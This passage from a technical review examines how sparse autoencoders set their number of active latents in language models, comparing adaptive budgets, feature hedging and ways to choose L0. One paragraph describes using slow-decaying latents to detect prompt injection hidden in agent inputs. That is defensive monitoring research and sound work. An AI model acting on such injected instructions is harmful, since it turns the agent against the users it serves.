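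The claim that SAEs cannot adjust to a growing number of active concepts holds for TopK but is too strong for adaptive rules. An adaptive SAE can still have too few active latents if its average budget is too low for the text as a whole.

A direct test would be to plot the average L0 of a JumpReLU or BatchTopK SAE against token position. If concepts accumulate and the SAE adapts, L0 should rise. A flat curve could mean either that concepts don't accumulate or that the SAE fails to pick them up. The test would need long texts. Bussmann and colleagues used sequences of at most 128 tokens, so the spread in their distribution can't come from long contexts.

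Another result from Lubana and colleagues suggests that the fixed count is not the main reason SAEs miss contextual information. They separated the activations for a story into a part that changes slowly from token to token, as a topic or scene might, and a part that changes quickly. They measured how closely the pattern of SAE scores matched each part, on a scale from 0 to 1. The match was 0.35 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part with both TopK and BatchTopK, and 0.37 and 0.54 with ReLU. If the fixed count were the main cause, BatchTopK should have matched the slow part better than TopK did. A likelier cause is that all of these SAEs process each activation vector on its own, which is why Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, a method that predicts part of each vector from the preceding ones.

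### Similar activations with different latents

Lubana and colleagues prove that when the budget is too small for a region of activations, the SAE must use different sets of latents for neighbouring points (*support switching*).

Suppose the activation vectors around some point fill a smooth m-dimensional patch, and the SAE has fewer than m active latents there. While the same latents stay active, the reconstruction varies along fewer than m directions, so it can't cover the patch. If the SAE still has low error across the whole patch, it must use different latents in different places.

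For example, suppose the activations lie on a flat, two-dimensional patch and only one latent is active per point. Each latent can only produce points along a line, so it takes many latents to cover the patch, one for each narrow strip. Two activations that differ only slightly, such as those for temperatures a degree apart, may then share no active latent, and anyone comparing their latents would think they were unrelated.

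The proposition does not specify how close together the two points have to be. One set of latents can reconstruct sufficiently close points with a small error, because the points are nearly identical. Switching becomes unavoidable only over distances that are large compared with the SAE's reconstruction error. Switching also doesn't prove that the budget is small, because an SAE with plenty of active latents may still divide a region among them.

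An adaptive rule could avoid forced switching by using more latents where the patch has more dimensions. But evidence from Llama suggests that SAEs with adaptive rules don't represent such patches neatly either.

### One concept, several latents

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts whose values vary continuously or in a cycle, such as age, temperature, colour and the day of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for each concept lay along a curve or curved surface, which the paper calls a concept manifold. The model seems to use these shapes. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed smoothly.

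They then trained five types of SAE on the same layer: L1-penalised, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, a type whose first latents must reconstruct the activation on their own. The sparsity settings were 64, 128 and 256 active latents, and they analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they selected latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept improving well past the number of latents an efficient representation would need, which is roughly one for each dimension of the flat space that contains the manifold. On the manifold of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the final digit, each active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

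Spreading a concept over many latents does not necessarily raise L0. Each latent might cover a separate stretch of the curve. For example, one latent might activate for Monday and another for Tuesday. The concept would then use many latents in the dictionary but activate only one per token. Bhalla and colleagues call this *shattering*. They use *dilution* for the case where the stretches overlap and several latents are active at once. The SAEs they trained on Llama mostly showed dilution, so a single concept probably adds several latents to L0.

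A token such as "1987" might have one active latent for the final digit and another for the decade. It isn't obvious whether these are two concepts or two parts of one concept, "year". There are at least two if concepts are single directions, but there may be only one if a whole curve can be a concept. Measuring L0 can't resolve this, because the answer depends on what counts as a concept.

The number of latents per concept also depends on the budget, k. Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents. Compact groups of latents represented the shapes best when k was about 4. Unrelated shapes shared latents when k was smaller, and redundant latents became active on each point when k was larger, even though the data contained the same number of shapes.

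Counting active groups of latents, instead of single latents as L0 does, would presumably give a number closer to the number of concepts on a token. Bhalla and colleagues looked for latents that tend to fire together, or to avoid firing together, more than their overall frequencies would explain. In a BatchTopK SAE with k = 64, this recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. They regard the method as a workaround because latents that respond to several different things blur the boundaries between groups.

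### Long activation vectors

Even if each concept had exactly one latent, BatchTopK's counts could be misleading, because BatchTopK tends to assign more latents to longer activation vectors, whether or not they contain more concepts.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, studied this effect in Qwen3-8B. Like many current language models, Qwen3-8B rescales the activation vector to a standard length before each component reads it, so its components respond mostly to direction. Swapping the directions of two tokens' activation vectors changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. An ordinary SAE reads the vector before this rescaling, so it responds to length as well as direction.

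They replaced the usual score with one in which training decides how much the length matters:

sᵢ = g · ‖x‖ᵃ · cos(x, wᵢ) + cᵢ

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the activation vector after subtracting the SAE's constant offset, cos(x, wᵢ) measures how well that vector's direction matches latent i, and g and cᵢ are a learned scale and offset. The score is essentially the ordinary one when a = 1 and doesn't depend on length when a = 0. The learned value of a was about 0.26 when all latents shared one value. When each latent had its own, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

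Naihin and Stambler compared the ordinary SAE with a new version that has a separate a for each latent. Both used BatchTopK with k = 80 and explained about 77% of the variance. On tokens that activated latents found only in the new SAE's dictionary, the ordinary SAE had 328 active latents on average and the new one had 122. The activation vectors and the average budgets were the same, so at least one of these figures is badly wrong as an estimate of the number of concepts.

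The ordinary SAE is more likely to be at fault. Of its 64,450 working latents, 55,789 had no counterpart in the other dictionary, and 86% of their activations fell on the longest quarter of the vectors. Even with these extra latents, the SAE reconstructed those vectors poorly, making them 9.5 times as long as the originals.

Length does carry some information, however, because adding concepts makes a vector longer. If n equally strong concepts have directions at right angles, the length of their sum is proportional to √n. Doubling the length this way takes four times as many concepts, but doubling the strength of the existing ones has the same effect. A correlation between length and L0 therefore can't show whether longer vectors contain more concepts or stronger ones. Strength may also matter in itself. On a test of detecting sentiment in reviews, the best single latent from the ordinary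 SAE was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the best from the new SAE.

TopK largely avoids this problem because it ranks scores only within a token. JumpReLU should be as vulnerable as BatchTopK. Naihin and Stambler tried to test this, but the L0 of their JumpReLU SAEs stayed in the thousands, too high for a fair comparison.

The effect also varies between models. Across eight detection tasks, the new score improved the accuracy of the best single latent by 14.6 percentage points on Qwen3-8B but only 3.4 on Gemma 2 2B. The benefit disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use an older kind of rescaling. So it is unclear how much length contributed to the range of one to more than 80 latents that Bussmann and colleagues reported for BatchTopK. They don't say whether they first scaled their activation vectors to a common length. Measuring with and without that step would show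 how much of the spread depends on length.

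## Can the budget be predicted from each token?

With BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the number of active latents on a token is however many scores pass the cutoff. Several newer methods estimate a suitable number first and then keep that many latents. Researchers have tried basing the estimate on the difficulty of the text, the reconstruction error and the length of the activation vector. Two other methods change what the budget has to cover, so that it is used mainly for what is new at each token.

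### A difficulty score for the text

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, start from the idea that harder texts need more latents. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of 250,000 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, from 0 to 10. The rating is a weighted average of six scores: conceptual density (25%), vocabulary (20%), syntax (20%), specialist knowledge (15%), logical structure (10%) and reliance on outside context (10%).

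They then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the entries of an activation vector, to predict each passage's rating from its last token. On Pythia-70M, the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings, and a small neural network did only slightly better, at 0.74. On Gemma 2 2B, the correlation reached 0.81 at the best layer.

The predicted complexity c determines k through an S-shaped curve:

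k = 20 + 300 / (1 + e^(−6(c/10 − 0.5)))

This gives k = 34 latents at c = 0, 170 at c = 5 and 306 at c = 10. The SAE then keeps the k highest scores, as in TopK. In one example, a passage rated 9.6 had a predicted complexity of 8.9 and received 294 latents.

Yao and colleagues report that their SAE has lower reconstruction error than TopK, BatchTopK and five other types of SAE at similar L0, on language models with up to 14 billion parameters. However, they trained every SAE in this comparison on only 250,000 activation vectors, or about 122 training steps. Bussmann and colleagues had trained BatchTopK on a billion tokens. The ranking may mostly reflect how quickly each type of SAE learns from very little data.

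One of their robustness checks also casts doubt on the explanation. On Gemma 2 2B, they made the curve steeper, so that k ranged from 58 to 315 across the test passages instead of from 143 to 225. Explained variance rose only from 0.738 to 0.742, even though the average k also rose by 44. In a separate test, about 100 extra latents per token added 0.025, so the 44 extra latents alone should have added about 0.011. Giving complex passages a much larger share of the latents therefore brought no visible benefit. If the method's advantage came from matching k to complexity, a closer match should have helped. Yao and colleagues instead interpret the small change as a sign that the method is robust.

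The paper also presents the method as a way to avoid searching for the right k, but someone still has to choose the limits of 20 and 320. Raising the upper limit to 640 increased the average k from 214 to 415.

A more basic difficulty is that the rating describes a whole passage, so a perfect probe would give "Canada" and the comma after it the same k. On Gemma 2 9B, k was 267 at the tenth token and 290 at the thousandth. The probe presumably detects mostly the kind of text, which is often clear after ten tokens. Parts of the rating, such as sentence length and passive voice, also measure difficulty for a human reader. A rare technical term can be hard for a reader but a single concept for the model.

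### A count learned from the error

*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that predicts a count k̂ from the activation vector, between zero and twice the intended average. The network learns from reconstruction error and a penalty on the average count, so it needs no complexity labels.

k̂ is hard to train because TopK keeps a whole number of latents. Changing k̂ from 31.2 to 31.3 makes no difference, so training has no slope to follow. During most of training, SoftSAE therefore uses Soft Top-K, which gives every latent a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to k̂. For token A from the earlier example, with scores of 5.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, a k̂ of 1.5 might give weights of 0.99, 0.31, 0.15 and 0.05. SoftSAE multiplies each score by its weight, so a slightly higher k̂ lets through slightly more of the weaker scores, and training can use the resulting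 change in error to adjust k̂.

With soft weights, the SAE can encode information in latents with tiny but non-zero weights and so use many more than k̂ latents. Stępień and colleagues prevent this by freezing the small network near the end of training and switching to ordinary TopK, with k̂ rounded to a whole number. On Gemma 2 2B, this final phase took 10,000 of about 146,000 steps.

Without a penalty, k̂ would simply rise to its maximum. The penalty is a softplus, a smooth version of a rule that charges only for exceeding the target k:

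penalty = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(β(average k̂ − k)))

With β set to 5, the penalty is 1.00 when the average is one latent over the target, 0.14 at the target and 0.001 one latent below it. A penalty that stayed at zero up to the target would have a sharp corner there, which is where training settles. The small penalty at and just below the target also helps in practice, because SAEs trained without this margin tended to use too many latents after training.

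On Gemma 2 2B, SoftSAE explained less of the variance than either TopK or BatchTopK at every target:

| Target k | TopK | BatchTopK | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.821 |
| 40 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.846 |
| 80 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.874 |
| 160 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.891 |
| 320 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.920 |

At the smaller targets, SoftSAE also used slightly fewer latents, which accounts for part of the gap. But at k = 320, SoftSAE and BatchTopK both averaged 302 latents, and BatchTopK still explained more. On CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors, SoftSAE did slightly better than TopK up to k = 140, while using more latents, and slightly worse from k = 180. It did worse than BatchTopK throughout.

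These results are a little odd, because the small network could output the same k̂ for every token, which would reproduce TopK. A perfectly trained SoftSAE should therefore do at least as well as TopK. The shortfall on Gemma probably comes from the training procedure, perhaps the late switch between soft and hard selection. SoftSAE also trained more slowly, taking about 6 hours against 2.5 on Gemma and 2 against 1.5 on CLIP. The slowest part is Soft Top-K, which becomes a bottleneck in large dictionaries. Stępień and colleagues accept worse reconstruction in return for what they regard as better latents, including less absorption at larger budgets.

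### Is a threshold's variation incidental?

BatchTopK already lets the number of active features vary from token to token, and it takes less than half the training time. Stępień and colleagues argue that this variation is "largely incidental" because several high scores on a token may reflect redundancy or noise rather than several distinct concepts.

A shared cutoff can keep redundant latents. Suppose an activation vector contains one concept at strength 3, and the dictionary has two latents for it, one aligned exactly with the concept's direction and the other at a cosine of 0.9 to it. Their scores would be about 3.0 and 2.7. A shared cutoff of 2 keeps both, although the second adds nothing. SoftSAE's small network could learn to output a k̂ of 1 for such vectors.

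But k̂ controls only how many latents stay active, and the scores determine which ones. If the same token also contains an unrelated concept whose latent scores 2.0, SoftSAE can't keep that latent without also keeping the higher-scoring redundant one.

"Incidental" also seems too strong a word for what the older rules do. SoftSAE's penalty depends only on the average k̂, so an extra latent adds the same amount to the penalty on every token. Training should raise k̂ on a token until the next latent would reduce the error by less than it adds to the penalty. JumpReLU's thresholds settle where the error a latent removes equals a fixed penalty, and in the idealised case BatchTopK's shared cutoff has the same effect. All three methods give more latents to the tokens where extra latents remove the most error. SoftSAE learns the number with a separate network, while the other two get it from the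 scores.

The predicted budget k̂ has much the same limits as the counts it would replace, because it reflects how hard an activation vector is to reconstruct with a particular dictionary.

The examples in Stępień and colleagues' paper fit this reading as well as they fit the paper's own interpretation, that k̂ follows the complexity of the input. On CLIP, the images with the lowest k̂ mostly showed one object on a plain background, and many were of birds. Those with the highest k̂ contained writing or several objects. For text, k̂ was higher when a passage took more context and background knowledge to understand. They suggest that birds score low because CLIP's representation of them is easy to separate from everything else, an explanation based on the representation rather than on how much is in the picture.

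They also removed parts of complex images to see how k̂ would change. Covering a part with a black rectangle lowered k̂, but blurring it or filling it in to match the background lowered k̂ more. Their explanation is that the rectangle's sharp edges partly register as information. Such edges may well take extra latents to reconstruct, even though they hardly count as another concept in the picture.

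So AdaptiveK's count follows a language model's ratings of how difficult the text is, and SoftSAE's follows how difficult the input is to reconstruct. Neither measures the number of concepts. A fairer test would use artificial data in which the number of concepts is known and varies between samples. If k̂ followed that number more closely than BatchTopK's count did, the result would justify the extra network.

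### Counting by length or by latent

The length of the activation vector offers another way to set the count. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, use the fact that when directions have length 1 and lie nearly at right angles, the length of their sum depends almost entirely on their strengths:

‖x‖ ≈ √(a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …)

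Their method, top-AFA (for Approximate Feature Activation), keeps the highest scores until their combined length, computed this way, approaches the length of the input activation vector, so the researcher doesn't choose k. Suppose the input length is 4.8 for both token A and token B. On token A, the top score is 5.0, so one latent is enough. On token B, the scores are 3.0, 2.8, 2.5 and 2.2, and the first three have a combined length of 4.81, so three latents are kept. On GPT-2, Lee and colleagues found that top-AFA matched or outperformed TopK and BatchTopK.

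Unlike BatchTopK, the rule doesn't give a vector more latents just because it is long, since the scores and the length they have to reach grow together. Its weakness is that it assumes concept directions are at right angles. Two concepts of strength 1 at right angles produce a vector of length 1.41. If their directions have a cosine of 0.31, like neighbours in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, the length is 1.62. Two accurate scores of 1 would still combine to only 1.41, so the rule would add latents for concepts that aren't there.

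Kola Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAEs, from 2024, let each latent be active on at most m tokens in a batch, with no limit on the number of latents per token. If m = 1 and the batch contains only tokens A and B, the first latent is assigned to A, where it scores 5.0 compared with 3.0 on B, and the other three are assigned to B. BatchTopK gives the same result. Feature Choice also guarantees places for latents that would otherwise never be selected and would become dead. But if m is the same for every latent, a latent for "noun" has the same limit as one for "Canada", which is clearly wrong for language. Ayonrinde's Mutual Choice SAEs drop this limit and allocate one total budget across all pairs of tokens and latents, which is essentially what BatchTopK does.

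### Paying only for what is new

All of these methods still budget for every concept present at a token, including those that earlier tokens have already established. In an article about Canadian trade, the concepts "country" and "North America" may be present for hundreds of tokens, and an ordinary SAE has to use latents for them at each one.

Lubana and colleagues' method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector into two parts. An attention layer, which language models also use to draw on earlier tokens, computes the predictable part from the preceding activation vectors. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK step then encodes the remainder, called the novel part. Both parts use the same dictionary, but the sparsity budget applies only to the novel part. At "Canada" in the trade article, the predictable part might supply "country" and "North America", so the budget would only need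 to cover "starts with C".

This replaces the assumption about the total number of concepts with one about the number of new concepts. Lubana and colleagues assume that the novel parts at different positions are independent draws from one distribution, which they acknowledge is also questionable. One training result suggests that a fixed count fits even new information poorly. When they used TopK on Llama 3.1 8B, the novel part often took over late in training and left the predictable part useless. Switching to BatchTopK made training stable, though they don't say why.

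On Gemma 2 2B, the predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the length of the reconstruction but alone explained only 11% to 17% of the variance. The novel part explained about 65%. Much of the predictable part changes slowly from token to token, so it adds much to the length but does little to distinguish one token from the next. It does seem to capture context. In short stories, its scores were similar for tokens within the same event and differed between events, a pattern that was much weaker in ordinary SAEs.

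However, the predictable part has no sparsity limit. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained the method on Gemma 2 2B with 20 novel latents per token and counted about 3,700 non-zero latents in the two parts together, too many for anyone to read. In their comparison, the method explained 62% of the variance and BatchTopK explained 73%, whereas Lubana and colleagues had found the two about equal. Lubana and colleagues had trained on twice as many tokens, which may partly explain the difference.

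Luo and colleagues propose a simpler way of carrying information forward. They first checked whether earlier latents could supply anything that ordinary SAEs miss. They added the previous token's latents to each reconstruction, with a fitted weight for each latent, and found a real but very small effect. The added latents removed 0.89% of BatchTopK's remaining error on Pythia-160M and about 0.40% on Gemma 2 2B, while latents from unrelated documents removed none.

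In a Persistent SAE, every latent has a memory, called its state, which fades at a rate the SAE learns. On each token, BatchTopK selects about 20 latents as usual, and their scores update the states:

new state = λ · (old state) + (1 − λ) · (score on this token)

The decoder reconstructs the activation vector from the states instead of the scores. Suppose a latent scores 10 on one token and zero afterwards. With λ = 0.1, its state is 9, then 0.9, then 0.09. With λ = 0.9, it is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. Each latent has its own λ, which training raises if carrying the latent's state forward helps to reconstruct later tokens. On Pythia-160M, half the latents had a λ below about 0.13, so their states decay almost completely within a token or two. About 5% had a λ above 0.44.

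The number of latents on a token now depends on whether one counts scores or states. On Gemma 2 2B, an average token had about 23 latents with a non-zero score and about 560 with a non-zero state. Most of these states are small values left over from earlier tokens. Using all the non-zero states, the SAE explained 72.5% of the variance, close to BatchTopK's 72.9%. With only the 20 largest states it explained 68.9%, and it needed 40 to match the 71.7% that BatchTopK reached with its 20 largest scores. Carrying information forward therefore didn't make the description of a token shorter.

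It does provide a way to sort latents by how long they stay active. The slowest latents, which Luo and colleagues found without using subject labels, tended to follow the subject of a passage. They were active more often than expected on punctuation and conjunctions, whereas the fastest latents were active more often on nouns. This casts some doubt on the intuition that a comma needs fewer latents than "Canada". A comma means little by itself, but the model may use its position to gather information about the sentence so far.

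Luo and colleagues also tested the slow latents on detecting prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. They ran Gemma 2 2B over recorded agent sessions, trained a probe at the last token of the injected text, and applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. Fast latents and ordinary SAEs gave the best detection at the injection, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens, while the slow latents kept a clearer signal.

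Fading memory alone probably doesn't explain this. Luo and colleagues' examples of slow latents for Gemma have λ between 0.77 and 0.92, and even at 0.92, a single activation shrinks to less than a trillionth of its size after 350 tokens. Unless a few much slower latents produced most of the signal, the same latents must have become active again, which Luo and colleagues suggest as one of two likely sources. In that case, Gemma's own activations still carried information about the injection hundreds of tokens later.

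## What goes wrong when the average budget is too small or too large?

An adaptive rule can use fewer latents on a comma and more on "Canada", but someone still has to set the average number per token. Researchers have mostly treated this choice as a trade-off in which more latents give a better reconstruction and fewer give a shorter explanation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the average has a correct value and that an SAE trained at a different one learns the wrong directions. If they are right, letting the budget vary between tokens can't make up for a wrong average.

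### Five concepts and a budget of 1.8

Their smallest experiment uses the five-concept dataset mentioned earlier, where samples contain two concepts on average. The concepts' directions are at right angles to one another in a 20-dimensional space. Concept 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

A BatchTopK SAE with an average L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered the average to 1.8 and started the SAE from the correct dictionary, so any change had to come from the training objective. Training moved the SAE away from it. The latents for concepts 1 to 4 each gained a component of concept 0, but no components of one another. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, the same four latents gained a negative component of concept 0.

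The mixing grew as the correlation got stronger and as L0 fell further short, and it disappeared when the correlation was zero. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents resembled the concepts so little that mixing was hard to measure.

Negative mixing may be the bigger problem in language, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative amount of "Harry Potter". Adding that latent's direction to a model's activations to steer it towards French poetry also subtracts some Harry Potter, and the negative of a concept's direction may not represent anything in the model.

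### Feature hedging

This kind of mixing is called feature hedging, a term from earlier work on SAEs with too few latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on data containing two concepts. When the concepts were independent, the latent learned only the first, and the SAE's constant offset b learned the second at a strength of 0.2, equal to the share of samples that contained it. When the second concept occurred more often with the first than without it, the latent also took on a positive component of the second. When it occurred less often with the first, that component was negative.

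These results make sense if the SAE estimates concepts that have no active latent. It can still reduce the squared error by adding such a concept's average strength. The offset supplies the same estimate for every token, and any active latent can correct it.

Suppose that in the five-concept data, concept 0 has strength 1 whenever it is present, but its own latent never fires. With a correlation of 0.4, concept 0 is present in 64% of the samples that contain concept 1 and in 24% of those that don't. The best guess for its strength is 0.64 when latent 1 is active and 0.24 when it isn't, so latent 1 can make up the difference by adding 0.40 of concept 0's direction. With a correlation of −0.4, the percentages are 16% and 56%, so the best addition is −0.40. With no correlation, both are 40%, and the offset alone is enough. At an L0 of 1.8, concept 0 presumably still has an active latent on many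 samples, so the corrections should be smaller than this.

A stronger sparsity penalty helps only in some cases. In the single-latent experiments, a large enough L1 penalty removed weak positive mixing, because a latent that includes some of a second concept also fires when that concept appears alone. It did not remove negative mixing, which never causes extra activations, and it also failed when the second concept occurred only with the first.

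A concept can lack an active latent because the dictionary has no latent for it or because the budget has no room for that latent on the token. To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. This measure fell sharply as the width grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but never reached zero. A very low L0 raised it for BatchTopK SAEs, but much less than a small width did. The test works by adding latents to the dictionary, so it is best suited to detecting a shortage of latents, and the weaker effect of L0 doesn't necessarily mean that L0 is unimportant.

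### Fifty concepts and three budgets

The larger experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* has 50 concepts at right angles in a 100-dimensional space, with random positive and negative correlations between them. The most common concept is about seven times as frequent as the rarest, and a sample contains 11 concepts on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on it with L0s of 5, 11 and 18.

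With an average budget of 11, the SAE learned every concept exactly. At 5, every latent mixed concepts, and the latents for common concepts were the most distorted. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed several concepts.

The damage at 18 has a different cause. When the budget is too large, many dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, so training does not favor the correct one. Suppose one latent points along "noun" and another along "country" minus 0.2 of "noun". A score of 1 on the second latent and 0.2 on the first then exactly reconstructs a token with only "country", and the encoder can easily compute these scores. This dictionary is wrong, but it only requires one more active latent on some tokens, which a large budget allows.

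An earlier blog post from the same project, *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, reports similar results with 20 concepts and a true L0 of about 5. With an L0 of 4, the latents for the most common concepts were the most distorted. With an L0 of 6, some latents were slightly wrong, and with an L0 of 8, most were badly wrong, though without the systematic mixing seen when the budget is too low. When the budget was too large, the latents for rare concepts were the most distorted, so a very high L0 is a risky choice for a safety researcher looking for a rare concept.

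The post also describes a way to learn the right dictionary without training at exactly the right L0. It adds together the errors from two budgets, one too small and one too large:

loss = (error with k = 4) + λ · (error with k = 8)

With λ = 1, the SAE still showed clear hedging, but with λ = 20 it recovered all 20 concepts. The small budget seems to rule out the wasteful dictionaries that the large budget permits, and the large budget removes most of the pressure to hedge. Choosing λ was easy here because the correct answer was known, which it wouldn't be for a language model.

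Whether training approaches the correct L0 from above or below also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE on the 50-concept data while lowering its L0 from 20 to 11, and it ended with the correct latents. Another SAE, whose L0 rose from 2 to 11, still had many wrong latents at the end. It seems that later training can't easily undo hedged latents, so it is safer to start with L0 too high and lower it.

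### Why reconstruction rewards the wrong dictionary

With an L0 of 5 on the 50-concept data, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73. A ground-truth SAE, whose latents Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set by hand to the 50 true directions, had an error of 4.88 at the same L0.

The higher figure is about what one should expect, because each sample contains 11 concepts on average and a correct dictionary with five active latents leaves out about six. The concepts have strengths close to 1, and the six left out are usually the weakest, so each adds about 0.8 to the squared error, for a total of about 4.8. The hedged dictionary has a lower error because its five active latents also contain estimates of the missing six.

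In a smaller example from the paper, "country" is present alone on 40% of tokens and together with "North America" on another 40%, always at strength 1, and only one latent may be active at a time. With one correct latent for each concept, the SAE misses one of the two whenever both are present, so the average error is 0.4. If the "country" latent instead points in a direction made of 0.6 "country" and 0.4 "North America", the error rises to 0.31 on tokens with "country" alone but falls from 1 to 0.08 on tokens with both, for an average of 0.15. Training on reconstruction error therefore favors the mixed latent over the correct one. The error would fall to zero if the dictionary had one latent for "country" and another for the two concepts together, an arrangement close to the pattern known as absorption.

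Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a more general result, for TopK SAEs that have no offsets and use the same directions in the encoder and decoder. If some tokens contain more than k concepts, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Mixing a small amount ε of concept j into latent i changes the average error at the rate

slope = −2 · P · (average of mᵢ · mⱼ)

Here P is the probability that latent i is active while concept j is present but has no active latent, and mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two concepts in those cases. Since strengths are positive, the slope is negative, so a little positive mixing always reduces the error.

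This proof only partly matches the experiments. It predicts positive mixing even between uncorrelated or negatively correlated concepts, but the five-concept SAEs showed no mixing between uncorrelated concepts and negative mixing between negatively correlated ones. This is probably because the proof leaves out the offset. The offset supplies the average strength of a missing concept, so the other latents only have to correct for whether the concept is more or less common than usual when they are active.

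### Ranking methods by reconstruction

Papers that propose a new kind of SAE usually plot its reconstruction error against L0 and treat the method with the lowest error at each L0 as the best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put their ground-truth SAE on such a plot, and it did worse than the trained SAEs at every L0 they tried below 11. The companion post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* points out that the SAE trained with an L0 of 1 reconstructed better than the ground-truth SAE, although its latents bore almost no relation to the true concepts. If researchers invented a training method that found the correct dictionary, it would do worse on this plot than methods that didn't, and they might well abandon it.

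This weakens some of the evidence for adaptive rules. Bussmann and colleagues used 16, 32 and 64 active latents when they found that BatchTopK reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations better than TopK did. If the correct average is much higher, BatchTopK's lower error could come from better directions or from more effective hedging, and the plot doesn't show which. The problem is less severe above the correct L0, where the true dictionary reconstructs almost perfectly, but many wrong dictionaries do too, and the plot doesn't show which kind was learned.

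*SynthSAEBench* shows the same disagreement in a larger artificial dataset. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to best match what the previous ones left unexplained, had the best reconstructions, but their latents matched the true concepts poorly. When the same concepts were represented in fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the concepts less well. Matryoshka SAEs explained relatively little variance but matched the concepts best.

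### Decoder pairwise cosine similarity

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain some of the same concept, their directions become more alike. Decoder pairwise cosine similarity measures this:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of different latents

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. The absolute value makes negative mixing count as well. For the five-concept data, a correct dictionary has a c_dec of 0. If latents 1 to 4 each contain a component of 0.2 along concept 0, each has a cosine of 0.2 with latent 0 and 0.04 with each of the other three, so c_dec is about 0.10.

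On the 50-concept data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and the minimum stayed near 11 when the concepts had to share 40 dimensions. JumpReLU SAEs also had their minimum there. Their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalties, so with this training recipe, JumpReLU came near the correct value without a search.

When the SAE had only 25 latents, the minimum moved to an L0 of about 7.6, the average number present among the 25 most common concepts. Even at that L0, the latents still contained some of the 25 concepts that the dictionary had no room for. The correct L0 therefore depends on the model, layer and dictionary width, and it equals the average number of concepts per token only when the dictionary has a latent for every concept.

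The curve of c_dec against L0 can be nearly flat over a wide range, so it is better at ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one. Plotting it also requires training many SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise c_dec, which worked well on artificial data but took a lot of tuning on language models.

c_dec makes sense only for comparing SAEs of the same kind that differ in L0, because a low value alone doesn't show that a dictionary is good. The useless dictionary described at the start, with two latents for each of the 512 entries of an activation vector, has a c_dec of only 0.001 because all its directions are at right angles or exactly opposite. Real concepts in superposition can't have a c_dec that low. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017,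 and related concepts such as "Canada" and "France" may well have more similar directions.

### Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, at many values of L0. They measured c_dec and also tested how well a classifier could detect labelled concepts from a few latents (sparse probing), using over 100 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. On both models, probing worked best at an L0 of around 200. As L0 fell below that, c_dec rose sharply.

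For Llama, the c_dec curve had a clear minimum, much like the curves from artificial data. For Gemma, the curve had a long, shallow stretch above 200, with its minimum somewhere in that stretch. The agreement with probing depends on using the bend just before the sharp rise instead of the minimum. That choice is reasonable if c_dec mainly detects budgets that are too small, but it leaves some room to pick the point that matches the probing results.

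Sparse probing is also a limited guide to the correct L0. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma 2 2B SAE so that each latent had the wrong direction, and the SAE's probing accuracy on the same set of tasks stayed at 0.881. Probing depends only on when latents are active and how strongly, while c_dec depends only on their decoder directions. Because neither result follows automatically from the other, it is more impressive that both point to an L0 of roughly 200.

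The best L0 for probing may be too high for other uses. On artificial data, Chanin found that latent directions stayed close to the true ones when L0 was high, but latents fired on the right samples less accurately once L0 passed an optimum. Probing scores followed the quality of the directions more closely than the firing accuracy, because a probe can learn its own cutoff and ignore a latent's weak false activations. Someone who treats any activation of a "deception" latent as an alarm doesn't filter out those false activations, and might do better with an L0 below 200.

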